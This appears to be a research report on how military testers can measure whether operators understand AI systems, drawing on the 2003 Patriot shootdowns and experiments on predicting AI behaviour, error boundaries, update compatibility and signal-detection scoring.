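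Part of the reason lies in how the Army studied operators. Its human-factors specialists examined displays and controls and collected opinions from panels of experts, as they had done when Patriot was a simpler system under more direct human control. When tests revealed problems with operators' performance, officials tended to call them training issues to be fixed later, but most were not fixed. Hawley saw a structural cause for this in a later test. The Army's independent evaluator could follow up equipment faults because programme managers had to produce a plan to correct them, but it judged that it had no authority to demand such plans from the commands responsible for training.

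### The 2006 test

After the war, the Army changed its training so that Patriot trainees now practise with incidents like those of 2003 and learn to question the computer's classifications. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists satellite radio links for battalion command posts and better identification software among the changes. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) quotes the Board as also recommending training that contains "unbriefed surprises".

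In 2006 the Army tested a major software upgrade meant to fix many of the faults the war had exposed. Hawley's team evaluated the soldiers' part in the test. The crews had completed their training events without reaching the required level of performance, and friendly-fire incidents like those of 2003 were still far too frequent. Testers mostly treated the operators as a secondary matter that questionnaires could cover. Hawley objected that operators new to a system often "don't know what they don't know". Organisers rewrote test events to suit the crews' limited skills, so it was hard to tell what a well-trained crew could have done with the upgrade. The request to release the software mostly left out the human problems.

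Eleven years later, Hawley wrote that such incidents still occurred in tests of Patriot upgrades, particularly when events departed from the script. Other air-defence crews have made similar mistakes. The cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy jet in December 2024 after misidentifying it as an anti-ship missile, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

### Other explanations

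Operators' understanding was only one factor. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame for the loss of the Tornado.

Central Command put more weight on the identification equipment and attributed the misidentification to a failure of the Tornado's transponder, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The RAF board agreed that a reply to the encrypted identification request would have prevented the engagement. It thought the transponder had probably lost power, a fault that the cockpit might not have shown the aircrew. The Patriot battery also lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted check that all coalition aircraft used. Even if the transponder failed, the Patriot crew's knowledge still mattered, because crews who knew how often identification failed in exercises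 would have had reason to treat the lack of a reply as weak evidence that an aircraft was hostile.

The procedures were also at fault. The Patriot crew followed the rules of engagement for self-defence, but the board concluded that those rules were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft. It thought the criteria for anti-radiation missiles should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have. The planners of the Tornado's route home had not taken account of where the Patriot batteries were. Even a crew that understood Patriot well might have fired under these rules, especially if they believed they had only seconds.

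The battery was also isolated, and the board considered that a crew with a wider view of operations would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly, even with its transponder silent. Isolation explains the F/A-18 shootdown less well, because that crew was in contact with the command post, and the contact made the error more convincing. Agreement between two batteries and their headquarters is weak evidence if all of them depend on the same radar design and share tracks over the same network.

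Of the explanations for the shootdowns, training relates most closely to what operators understood, but it also covers other factors. The Tornado board described the crew as fully trained, in a programme that concentrated on generic threats and gave little attention to false alarms. Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system because they expected missiles with chemical warheads, and hesitating over a real one could have killed many people on the ground. The Defense Science Board judged that largely automatic operation was well suited to heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions.

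Hawley's account deserves some caution because the shootdowns vindicated him. He had warned the Army about automatic mode in a 1992 paper, which he and his colleagues later published in *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005). His reports are also the main public source on the test history, since the full American inquiries are classified. But the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions about trust and automation.

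A working transponder would have prevented the Tornado shootdown, and tighter criteria or a better communications link might well have done so, even if the crew had understood Patriot no better. The case for blaming poor understanding is stronger for the F/A-18, because another crew checked the data and held fire. That crew showed that checking could work, but it had more time, so the crew under apparent attack may not have been able to do the same.

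### Written rules and learned models

Engineers wrote Patriot's rules, so before the war they could have worked out which flight paths would make the system classify a silent aircraft as an anti-radiation missile. Instructors could then have taught this to crews. After the accident, the RAF board could identify the criteria at fault. A learned model has no such list of criteria to inspect or narrow, so the Patriot case offers little guidance on how to find a learned model's limits or explain its classifications to an operator.

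Patriot was not fully predictable, even though its rules were readable. Neither the soldiers in Kuwait nor Raytheon's trainer could explain the false tracks. The defence analyst John Pike, whom Riggs interviewed, suspected that too many radars were reporting separate tracks to the same computers.

The operators' problem applies more directly to neural networks. Hawley and colleagues call it the Catch-22 of supervisory control, in which a force automates a task because it expects the machine to do better than people, then relies on people to notice when the machine is wrong. With both Patriot and neural networks, this is difficult because errors are rare, time is short and most of what appears on the screen is correct.

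Testers' findings could also fail to reach trainers with any technology. Patriot's weakness persisted for a decade, so the Army had ample time to warn its crews. A force that keeps retraining a machine-learning model would have less time before each warning went out of date.

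## Testing mental models by asking people to predict an AI's behaviour

Before the 2003 war, nobody appears to have checked what Patriot crews expected their system to do. A direct way to check is to show operators a situation, ask what the system will do, and compare their answers with what it does. Researchers have tried this with game-playing programs, image classifiers and language models (the programs behind chatbots). Most participants were students, gamers or people paid to take part online, so the experiments are better evidence on how to measure mental models than on what service members understand.

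### An AI with planted faults

One of the experiments closest to a military task came from a programme on explainable AI that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran from 2017 to 2021. The programme looked for ways to show users why an AI does what it does. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes how a team led by the company Charles River Analytics tested its explanations on people playing a small combat game.

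The team built the game inside StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game. Each participant used two groups of five marines to defend a base against enemies that arrived three at a time from the edges of the map. The participant could command both groups or hand one to an AI. Commanding both at once was hard, so the AI was worth using when it worked. After each wave of enemies, the participant scored 20 points for every surviving marine and up to 100 for the state of the supply depot, for a maximum of 300.

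The researchers altered the AI to fail in about a third of the waves. In those waves, its marines would stop shooting and walk towards the enemy. Each failure had an exact trigger. In one version, the AI failed whenever there was an enemy in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Because the researchers had planted the faults, they had a short and correct statement of when the AI would fail, which testers of ordinary neural networks lack.

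Participants first played alone, then with the AI but no explanations, and finally with the AI after studying explanations of its behaviour. A separate program produced the explanations. It had learned from several hundred recorded games which features of a situation changed the AI's actions. XAITK's *Counterfactual Explanations for Enhancing Human-Machine Teaming* gives the example that the AI would have moved to a certain square "if the number of enemies in the top half was greater than 2". Participants studied these statements alongside replays, not during play. An experimenter first had them read explanations aloud and reflect on them, and then they explored further on their own.

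After the explanations, participants had more accurate mental models and scored higher. They used the AI more in waves where it would do well and less in waves where it would fail. Druce and colleagues found no evidence of a significant improvement without explanations. Some participants also worked around the faults. Players who knew about the bottom left quarter often used their own marines to draw enemies out of it, so that the AI kept fighting. This workaround is stronger evidence of understanding than a good questionnaire score, because a player who merely distrusted the AI would have switched it off and would not have known which enemies to move.

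The experiment has several weaknesses. Druce and colleagues leave the number of participants and the detailed statistics to a separate account, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge. The same people played all three stages, so practice may have helped them in the last one. Charles River Analytics' own summary, *CAMEL*, reports that the evaluation supported all its major hypotheses, but the company was evaluating explanations it had developed under a contract worth almost $8 million. The planted faults were also much simpler than natural ones.

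Two smaller studies from the same project had less encouraging results. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Druce, Harradon and Tittle (2021) had 18 people watch three AI players of the arcade game Amidar, and gave explanations to only some of them. The participants then predicted from 36 still frames how well each AI player would do. Those given explanations rated the system far more acceptable (4.02 out of 5, against 2.67) but predicted its performance only slightly better. Charles River Analytics also found, among 22 people working with software that detected pedestrians in images, that explanations raised trust and acceptance but not the accuracy of predictions. If the researchers had used only questionnaires, they would have concluded that both sets of explanations worked.

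### Wrong ideas that persist

The StarCraft participants had each played the game for 50 to 100 hours. They were used to commercial game AI, which developers tune carefully to behave as players expect, and some of them refused to use the experimental AI after a few bad failures. Others understood correct explanations but rejected them because they thought no human would fail in that way. Many described the AI as a person who was "scared of the big enemies" or felt overwhelmed. People credited the AI with goals and tactics because of simple behaviour, such as attacking the nearest enemy.

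The researchers had made a similar mistake. Their Amidar player seemed to dodge enemies cleverly, turning into a side street at the last moment, and they spent a long time trying to get sensible explanations of its tactics. When they removed some enemies and moved the player to other parts of the board, its scores collapsed. The AI had memorised good moves for familiar positions and had no general tactics to explain. Specialists can watch their own system for weeks and misread it, so a few successful missions are weak evidence that a crew understands theirs.

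### Ways to measure a mental model

In a prediction task, a test team records what the system does in a range of situations. It then shows each situation to an operator with the output hidden, asks for a prediction and often a confidence rating, and scores the answers against the record. *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) summarises an experiment of this kind with 124 people. An AI controlled a tank in the middle of a board divided into four quarters. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which quarter the tank would attack next, then saw what it did.

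Guessing among four quarters gives the right answer 25% of the time, and guessing among the vehicle software's twelve labels gives it about 8% of the time. As the number of possible outputs grows, most people's scores approach zero, and marking answers only as right or wrong no longer separates someone with a fair idea of the system from someone with none. Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024) faced this problem in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, where they asked 86 people to predict an AI's next move on a board of 36 squares. They propose partial credit based on the AI's own scores for the options, so that a participant who names the AI's second choice earns more than one who names its thirtieth.

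For example, if the vehicle software displays "rocket launcher" but "truck" came a close second, an analyst who predicted "truck" would get most of the marks. That credit depends on how close the two labels were for the software, not on what happens if a force fires at a truck. A military test team would need to count dangerous errors separately.

Knowledge tests are simpler. The team writes questions about how the system works, takes the correct answers from its documentation and gives every operator the same test. One question for the drone unit might be "What does the screen show when the camera sees a vehicle that is none of the twelve types?" The options could be nothing, the word "unknown", the name of the closest type, or a warning. These tests are quick to give and easy to score, but an analyst may remember the right answer from a briefing and still believe the label the system gives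 a combine harvester.

Testers can also ask operators to explain how the system works. At the end of their two-hour session, participants in the tank experiment wrote down how they thought the AI made its decisions, and researchers scored the answers with a rubric. A team testing the vehicle software might ask each analyst to explain it to a new colleague, then award points for stating that it compares each vehicle with twelve known types, that it always shows the closest, and that the label doesn't indicate how close the match was. Open answers can reveal misconceptions that no one would have thought to include in a multiple-choice test. But they favour people who express themselves well, and two markers may disagree on a score.

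To find out what helps people understand an AI, researchers vary the information they receive. In the tank experiment, one group saw no explanations, a second saw maps of the AI's attention, a third saw bars showing the reward the AI expected from each option, and a fourth saw both maps and bars. Only the group with both wrote significantly better accounts of the AI than the group with neither. The bars were more useful than the maps for predicting the AI's behaviour, but every group's results were very inconsistent. A programme office choosing between two displays could therefore reach different conclusions depending on whether it tested people's accounts or their predictions.

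People also use the same information differently. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026), 18 participants said they trusted estimates of a robot's chance of success and 11 were sceptical of them. One participant would consult the robot's past results only if the earlier task was similar enough to the new one, and would otherwise go by "gut".

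*DARPA XAI Literature Review* (2019) describes prediction tasks followed by interviews as a promising way to study mental models, since the interviews can show why people's predictions were right or wrong. Dodge and colleagues developed a more structured version from the after-action review, a procedure that the US Army devised in the 1970s. Participants say what they think should happen in the next three rounds of a game, watch the rounds, and describe what happened. They then say why they think it happened and what they would change in the AI's decisions. People who followed this procedure found more of an AI's reasoning flaws, with fewer false alarms, than people who had the same explanations without the procedure.

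Interviewers can also learn things they had not thought to ask about. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) studied first-time users of AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer. One participant had expected to supply the source material for a set of slides and was surprised when the agent did the research itself. A test team worried about excessive trust might not have asked whether users expect too little of the system.

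No method measures a mental model directly. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* points out that people's accounts of their own thinking are not fully reliable, and that their behaviour also reflects workload, stress and fatigue. An analyst who fails a prediction item may misunderstand the software or just be tired. A finding is therefore much more convincing when two methods agree on it.

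### What people expect of an AI before and after they see its results

In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), Kelly, Kumar and colleagues asked people to predict an AI's scores instead of its individual answers. Their 203 participants, all American workers on an online platform, answered 16 sets of 12 multiple-choice questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. One question was which Middle Eastern country has Damascus as its capital. After each set, participants estimated how many questions they had answered correctly and how many another person or an AI had. Two-thirds of the participants then saw the real scores.

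Participants who saw no scores rated the AI on average 3.0 points out of 12 above themselves, but rated other people only 0.8 points above themselves. The researchers had chosen AI models and people with similar accuracy, so the results did not justify the difference. Participants who saw the scores adjusted their ratings quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. By the end, they still rated an accurate AI about 0.6 points higher than an equally accurate person. When the AI scored about three points below the average participant, people still expected it to do about as well as they did.

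To examine these estimates, Kelly and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing that separates a candidate's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In its simplest form, the expected number of correct answers depends on

θ = a − d,

where a is ability and d is difficulty. The researchers applied the same formula to perceived performance, so that a became the ability a participant attributed to the AI and d the difficulty they thought a set would pose for it. They compared a version with one ability for everything with a version that had a separate ability for each topic. The second was better at predicting estimates that the researchers had held back from the analysis. People did therefore notice that the AI had strengths and weaknesses.

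But participants underestimated how much the AI's performance varied between topics. They expected an AI that was good at one topic to be good at the others, far more than they expected this of a person, even though the AI and human scores varied between topics in nearly the same way. After seeing the less accurate AI's disappointing scores in the first round, participants lowered their estimates for all four topics, including mathematics and video games, where their first estimates had already been too low. After 16 sets, their estimates for the separate topics were still too close to the AI's overall average. An analyst who thinks this way might see the vehicle software mislabel trucks and stop trusting its labels for tanks, even though those labels could be excellent.

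The experiment provides limited evidence about operators because trivia is very different from target recognition, the language models were weak by later standards, and the workers had no professional reason to study them. However, participants received a complete and accurate score after every set, whereas an analyst in a drone unit may never find out whether a label was right. The conditions for learning are therefore probably worse in the field.

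### Predicting language models

Several experiments published in 2025 and 2026 concern generative AI, which DoD Manual 5000.101 excludes. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025), participants made their own choices in economic problems involving risk, delayed rewards, sharing and strategy, then predicted what OpenAI's GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user. They earned a bonus if their predictions were close to the model's average choice.

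In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Individuals also tended to predict that the model would choose as they had. He and colleagues represent these two errors in a formula:

prediction = ρ × own choice + (1 − ρ) × average human choice + r × b.

Here b is the difference between the AI's choice and the average human choice. Someone who understands the AI perfectly has ρ = 0 and r = 1. A higher ρ means people project more of themselves onto the AI, and a lower r means they overlook more of the difference between the AI and people in general.

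In an invented example, people invest 50 out of 100 tokens on average and the AI invests 80, so b is 30. With ρ = 0.4 and r = 0.2, a cautious person who would invest 30 predicts that the AI will invest 12 + 30 + 6 = 48, and a bold person who would invest 70 predicts 28 + 30 + 6 = 64. Both predictions are well below 80, and they differ by 16 tokens even though they are about the same AI.

In this experiment, people with more experience of generative AI predicted no better than those with less. Participants in a second version predicted other people's choices much more accurately than GPT-4o's. The finding applies more directly to software that recommends plans than to software that identifies vehicles, because economic choices, like plans, have no single right answer. A cautious staff officer might assume that a planning assistant weighs casualties against speed as the officer would.

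People also generalise badly from one of an AI's answers to another. Vafa and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, showed participants how an agent had done on one question and asked how it would do on another. According to He and colleagues' summary, participants predicted well when the agent was human and poorly when it was a language model. The participants' stated reasons suggest why. One wrote, "This question is just math, it should know". That would be a reasonable inference about a person good at mathematics, but a language model can solve a hard problem and fail a simple one.

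A model's own explanations might help people predict its behaviour. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested this with 28 people and GPT-4. Participants saw a yes-or-no question, such as "Do all birds fly?", with the model's answer. They then predicted its answer to a slightly different question, such as "Do some birds fly?", rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and wrote down their reasoning. Afterwards, they repeated the task while also seeing the model's explanation of its first answer.

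The explanations made people much more confident in their predictions, raising average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Some participants dropped a correct prediction after reading a plausible detail that was irrelevant to the model's next answer. The explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. Operators in a military test would probably give excellent ratings to an explanation feature that made them more confident, even if it barely improved their predictions.

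In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) used payments to measure what people expected of an AI tool. They showed 577 Americans ten attempts by the tool to draw diagrams, and paid them ten cents each time they correctly predicted whether it would succeed. The tool failed once, three times or five times, on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams and earn 50 cents for each success. The price was set at random, and participants paid it and used the tool only if they had bid at least that much, so their best strategy was to bid what the chance was worth to them.

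The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. If participants had taken the observed success rate as their own chance of success, those chances would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. Bids therefore fell as failures increased, but by only 6 cents instead of 20. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so doubts about their own skill may have kept bids low after a single failure. Bids did not differ significantly between failures on easy and hard diagrams, although the researchers had expected failures on easy ones to lower bids more.

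GPT-4 and GPT-4o are several generations behind the best models of late 2026, so the accuracy figures may not apply to newer models. He and colleagues expect people to keep projecting their own choices onto the model even if it improves, because this tendency depends on differences between users.

### Right predictions for the wrong reasons

An operator can predict a system correctly without understanding it, as when an analyst has only noticed that the software gives tractors military labels. There is a good case that a mental model need only be useful, though the usual worry is that an operator who lacks understanding will fail as soon as conditions change. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* cites studies of people who were expert at controlling complex systems, but whose apparent mental models differed systematically from how the systems worked. People simplify because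 a full account would take too much effort to use. An analyst who thinks of the vehicle software as an eager recruit who never admits ignorance can correctly predict how it will label a harvester, even though this is a false picture of a neural network.

This argument is convincing for operators, who have to use the system and not repair it, but it depends on what "useful" covers. A wrong idea is useful only where it gives the same predictions as a right one, so testers should look for situations in which the predictions differ. A truck in sunshine is a poor test item because an analyst who thinks the software goes blank when unsure and one who knows it always guesses will both expect the label "truck". A harvester is a better item because the first analyst will expect a blank and the second will expect a guess. If an analyst predicts correctly over a good range of such items, any remaining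 errors in their theory matter little. Interviews are a good source of these items because they reveal which wrong ideas are common.

### Scores that depend on the scenarios

Hong and Roth's participants predicted 82% of GPT-4's answers correctly when the new question changed only a word such as "all" or "some". When the new question reversed an assumption in the original, the same participants predicted 36% of its answers correctly, worse than a coin toss. Success also varied markedly from one decision to the next in the tank experiment.

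Testers can't avoid this dependence, but they can make it visible by fixing the mix of scenarios before the test, basing it on the missions that the force expects to carry out, and reporting results for each type of scenario as well as the average. Rare but dangerous situations need their own score, because common cases, such as trucks in sunshine, would outweigh them in an average. Hong and Roth similarly conclude that the choice of questions is part of the evaluation and not a neutral detail. These steps don't help with behaviour that testers haven't thought of, since they can't ask about it.

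### Questions that teach

An analyst who has to predict how an AI will label a harvester learns that harvesters deserve attention. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* warns that merely asking an operator how trustworthy an AI is may make the operator more sceptical. Crews who take a thorough test may therefore understand the system better than crews in the field who never took it. Dodge and colleagues asked for predictions partly to make people think critically about the AI instead of going along with it.

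One remedy is to begin with open questions that don't suggest what to think about. In *Thought Bubbles*, Mohaddesi, Chicoine and colleagues (2023) studied 250 people playing a game about supplying drugs to hospitals. Every four weeks of game time, eight times in all, the player's boss asked, "How do you think we are doing Kate?" The researchers could use the answers to follow how players' understanding changed. In an exercise, a commander could ask an analyst a similar question over the radio, and testers could leave specific questions until afterwards. They could also question only half the crews beforehand and see whether those crews then performed differently.

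The effect may also be smaller than testers fear. Participants in the tank experiment made 14 predictions, saw the right answer each time, and showed no sign of improving.

### Experts who become rigid

Experience can make a mental model harder to change. The StarCraft players rejected correct explanations partly because of their long practice with other game AI. Some researchers think mental models change faster in less experienced operators. A veteran analyst who has spent years with an older classifier might do worse on a new one than a recruit.

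Still, experts' expectations save time and are often right, and the StarCraft players eventually improved. Druce and colleagues attribute the improvement to sharply contrasting examples of good and bad AI behaviour and to consistent explanations in the language of the game. Veterans' rigidity is therefore a reason to include them in the test and to report their results separately.

### Test users who are less experienced than later users

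When a system is new, a low score in an operational test could reflect a lack of practice that crews will overcome with time. Crews in the test may have had a few weeks of training, while the crews who later depend on the system may have had years.

Programme offices have an obvious interest in this argument, but the experiments give it limited support. Kelly and colleagues' participants did most of their learning in the first few rounds and were still wrong after that. Experience with generative AI did not help people predict GPT-4o's behaviour. But none of these studies lasted long enough to rule out improvement over months. The best way to find out is to test crews with different amounts of practice, and to test again after the system has been in service for some time. If scores rise with practice, the programme office has evidence for its claim. Even if they do, new crews will keep arriving,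 and the first crews may go to war before they have had years to learn.

### No validated military scale

Military testers still lack a validated scale for mental models, meaning a questionnaire that researchers have checked against other evidence. This makes it hard to compare programmes, but it is a weak reason not to test. Testers do not need a scale to show that an operator's prediction was wrong, because they can check it against what the system did. A general questionnaire also could not cover snow or harvesters, which the drone unit needs to know about. The Amidar questionnaire included a statement that seems ideal for a standard scale, "I am able to predict how the Automated Game Player will play the game". Checking whether people who agree with it can predict the system would take a prediction task, so military testers will need such tasks even to develop the scale.

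## Testing whether people know where an AI fails

To measure boundary awareness, testers ask operators when the system will be right rather than what it will do. An analyst may not know which label the vehicle software will give a truck half hidden by trees, but may know from experience that the label will probably be wrong, which is enough to decide whether to check it. Scoring the answers takes only simple arithmetic, but testers must first find out where the system fails, which is harder.

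### The error boundary

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, use the term "error boundary" for the dividing line between the inputs an AI gets right and those it gets wrong. They define it as a function. If x is an input and h(x) is the AI's answer to it, then

f(x, h(x)) = true if the answer is correct, false if it is wrong.

The operator's belief can be written in the same way:

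m(x′) = trust or distrust.

Here x′ is the situation as the operator sees it, which may differ from what the AI receives. A doctor may know that a patient skips their pills even though the electronic record doesn't show it, and the AI may have test results the doctor hasn't seen.

An operator has perfect boundary awareness if m returns "trust" wherever f returns "true", and "distrust" everywhere else. When m and f disagree, the operator either acts on a wrong label or wastes time checking a correct one.

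The error boundary is more detailed than the performance envelope, which describes conditions rather than single inputs. Snow may be outside the vehicle software's envelope, but in the invented figures the software still labels 60% of vehicles in snow correctly.

### Learning the boundary in a game

Bansal and colleagues built a game to test what makes an error boundary easy to learn. A worker on an assembly line decides whether each passing object is defective, and an AI called Marvin recommends an answer. The worker can accept the recommendation or press a "compute" button, which always gives the right answer but earns nothing. Accepting a correct recommendation earns 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one costs 16. The game assigns defects at random, so workers can't learn to spot them and can make money only by learning when Marvin is wrong.

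The researchers hired 25 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk for each version of the game. In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. One worker lost money on a small red circle and began to overrule Marvin on those. The worker then lost money on small blue circles, began to overrule Marvin on those too, and made another mistake on a red one before realising that colour didn't matter. Most of this worker's mistakes came before round 45. A drone analyst who learned the same way would have to act on several wrong labels before learning where the AI fails.

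Boundaries with fewer conditions were easier to learn. Workers earned more when Marvin failed on one combination, such as red squares, than when it failed on either of two, such as red squares and small circles. They also generally earned less when each object had more visible features, because there were more possible explanations for each error.

Randomness in Marvin's errors made learning even harder. In some versions, Marvin was always right outside the boundary but wrong only 85% or 70% of the time inside it. The share of workers making the best choice still rose towards 100%, although at 70% many workers stopped trusting Marvin even where it was right. In another version, Marvin was wrong 85% of the time inside the boundary and 15% of the time outside it. Workers hardly improved, and only about half made the best choice.

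Real systems mostly resemble this last version. The vehicle software is wrong 40% of the time over snow and 5% of the time in clear weather, so an analyst will see both errors and correct labels in each condition. Some errors may also look random only because their cause, such as a slight change in how the drone compresses its video, is not visible on the screen.

However, the payoffs may explain part of the result. Accepting Marvin's advice outside the boundary in the hardest version earned an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent. Workers who pressed "compute" there gave up very little, so they had little reason to learn the difference.

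Bansal and colleagues also excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove people who were not really trying. This is common in online research, but it means that the results come from the better learners, while a military force also has to send its weaker analysts on missions.

They advise developers to consider a model's error boundary as well as its accuracy, and sometimes to choose a slightly less accurate model whose errors follow a simpler pattern. After their StarCraft experiment, Druce and colleagues similarly suggested that a simpler, more consistent and less capable AI may make a better partner. A programme office that compares bids only on accuracy would miss this trade-off.

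### When an update moves the boundary

An update that makes an AI more accurate can make the people using it less accurate. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who has learned over a year to trust a program's advice on elderly patients. The developer then replaces the program, which was 95% accurate, with one that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients, and the doctor keeps trusting its advice on them.

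The researchers tested this in the assembly-line game. Each worker played 150 rounds, and an update after round 75 raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For one group, the update removed some errors and added none. If Marvin had failed on blue squares, for example, it might now fail only on small blue squares. For another group, the update introduced errors on objects Marvin used to get right. For a third group, the update kept the boundary of Marvin's errors the same but reduced the number of errors inside it.

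Workers whose update added no new errors earned more than workers who got no update. Those whose update brought new errors earned less than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to learn the boundary again. The effect was so lopsided because a worker who went on overruling Marvin on large blue squares missed out on 4 cents each time, while one who trusted it on a newly unreliable object lost 16 cents.

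The same could happen to the drone unit. Suppose a new version of the vehicle software is right 90% of the time over snow, up from 60%, but only 80% of the time in clear weather, down from 95%. If half the missions take place in each condition, overall accuracy rises from about 78% to 85%. Analysts who still accept labels in clear weather and check them in snow will now accept 20 wrong labels in every 100 instead of 5, and will spend their checking time on snow labels, 90% of which are now right.

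To measure how far an update preserves what users have learned, Bansal and colleagues define a compatibility score:

C = (cases that both versions get right) ÷ (cases that the old version gets right).

For example, if the old version labels 80 of 100 test scenes correctly, and the new version labels 85 correctly but gets 10 of the original 80 wrong, then C = 70 ÷ 80, or 87.5%.

The researchers calculated this score for programs that predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital. They trained one version of each program on 200 examples and another on 5,000. The larger training set always improved predictions, but compatibility ranged from 40% to 76%. In the worst case, the better version got wrong 60% of the cases that the earlier version had got right. Few real updates involve 25 times as much data, so these figures probably overstate the usual disruption.

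Developers can reduce it by changing what they ask the training process to minimise. Training normally minimises a loss L, a number that grows as the model makes more and worse errors. Bansal and colleagues add a second term:

new loss = L + λD.

D penalises errors on cases that the old version got right, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. In their tests, a moderate λ improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but raising compatibility close to 100% could make the model noticeably worse.

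Compatibility is worth measuring in military tests because it takes little work. A test agency that holds its own test data can run both versions of the AI on it and list the scenes where the result has changed. In the example above, 10 scenes have gone from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right, so testers can check whether analysts have kept up with the changes by questioning them about only those 25. However, the score counts every scene equally, and one new error on an ambulance may matter more than ten on tanks.

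Later research suggests that users often don't notice when an update makes a system worse. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) summarises a study in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had lowered its performance. It also summarises a study in which simply telling people about an update helped to repair trust after failures. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) argues that the danger from updates is greatest for users who already know a system well and rely on it. Teams recover as users learn the new version, provided the users find out when it was wrong.

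### Research since 2019

The idea that users should know an AI's error boundary has become common in research on human-AI teams. *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines a mental model as an understanding of a system's strengths, weaknesses and error boundaries, which combines two of the things that Pentagon guidance treats separately. But few experiments compare different patterns of error. *Navigating AI Errors* (July 2026) notes that little earlier research had done so.

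Recent work suggests that people outside the laboratory may not get the feedback they need to learn where an AI fails. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) examined 100,000 conversations between people and chatbots. In 79% of the cases where the AI failed, the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. Some of those users may have noticed and said nothing, so the figure doesn't measure how many were deceived. When the researchers replaced the chatbots' answers with those of three newer models, failures became much rarer, but the great majority of those that remained were still invisible in this sense. Better models may therefore give users fewer chances to learn where the models fail.

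People may also ignore the feedback they do receive. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) reanalyses an earlier experiment to separate learning from inertia, in which people leave their stated expectation of an AI unchanged. This distinction is useful to trainers because an analyst who hasn't revised an opinion of the software since the first week needs a reason to reconsider it, while one who revises too much after each error needs better figures on its performance.

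Anthis and colleagues, whose participants bid for the use of a diagram tool, propose that two properties of a boundary affect how people react to it: how well it matches their expectations and how clearly they can see it. A calculator's abilities are unlike a person's, since it is superhuman at arithmetic and can do nothing else, but people know what it can do. By this account, a boundary doesn't have to make sense in human terms as long as it is easy to notice. The researchers offered the idea to explain an unexpected result and have not yet tested it.

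### Scoring an operator's answers

Suppose that testers show an analyst 40 scenes with the labels hidden. The vehicle software is right on 30 of them and wrong on 10. For each scene, the analyst says whether the software will get it right. The analyst predicts failure for every vehicle that is partly hidden by trees, with these results:

| Analyst's prediction | Software was wrong (10 scenes) | Software was right (30 scenes) |
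|---|---|---|
| "It will fail" | 6 | 6 |
| "It will work" | 4 | 24 |

The analyst is correct on 6 + 24 = 30 scenes out of 40, or 75%. A colleague who knows nothing about the software and answers "it will work" every time is also correct on 30. Percentage correct therefore can't distinguish an analyst who foresaw most of the failures from one who foresaw none.

Signal detection theory, which researchers developed for tasks such as spotting aircraft on radar, offers a better score. It uses two rates. The hit rate H is the share of real failures that the analyst predicted, here 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6. The false-alarm rate F is the share of successes that the analyst wrongly expected to be failures, here 6 ÷ 30 = 0.2. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is

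d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Since z(0.6) is 0.25 and z(0.2) is −0.84, the analyst's d′ is about 1.1. The colleague has the same rate in both columns, namely zero, and so shows no ability to tell failures from successes. (The formula has no finite value when a rate is exactly zero, but testers can score anyone who always gives the same answer as 0.) An analyst who predicted failure at random on a fifth of the scenes would also score about 0.

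Under the payoffs from the assembly-line game, accepting a right label earns 4 cents and accepting a wrong one loses 16. The colleague would accept all 40 labels, 30 of them right and 10 wrong, and lose 40 cents overall. The analyst would accept 28 labels, 24 of them right and 4 wrong, and gain 32 cents.

Sensitivity also measures knowledge separately from caution. A third analyst might predict failure much more readily, on 9 of the 10 scenes where the software was wrong and 18 of the 30 where it was right. This analyst would be correct on only 21 scenes, or 53%, but d′ would be about 1.0 and the winnings would again be 32 cents. The two analysts know about equally well where the software fails, but differ in how much risk they accept. Telling them more about trees would not change their caution, but guidance on the consequences of a wrong label might.

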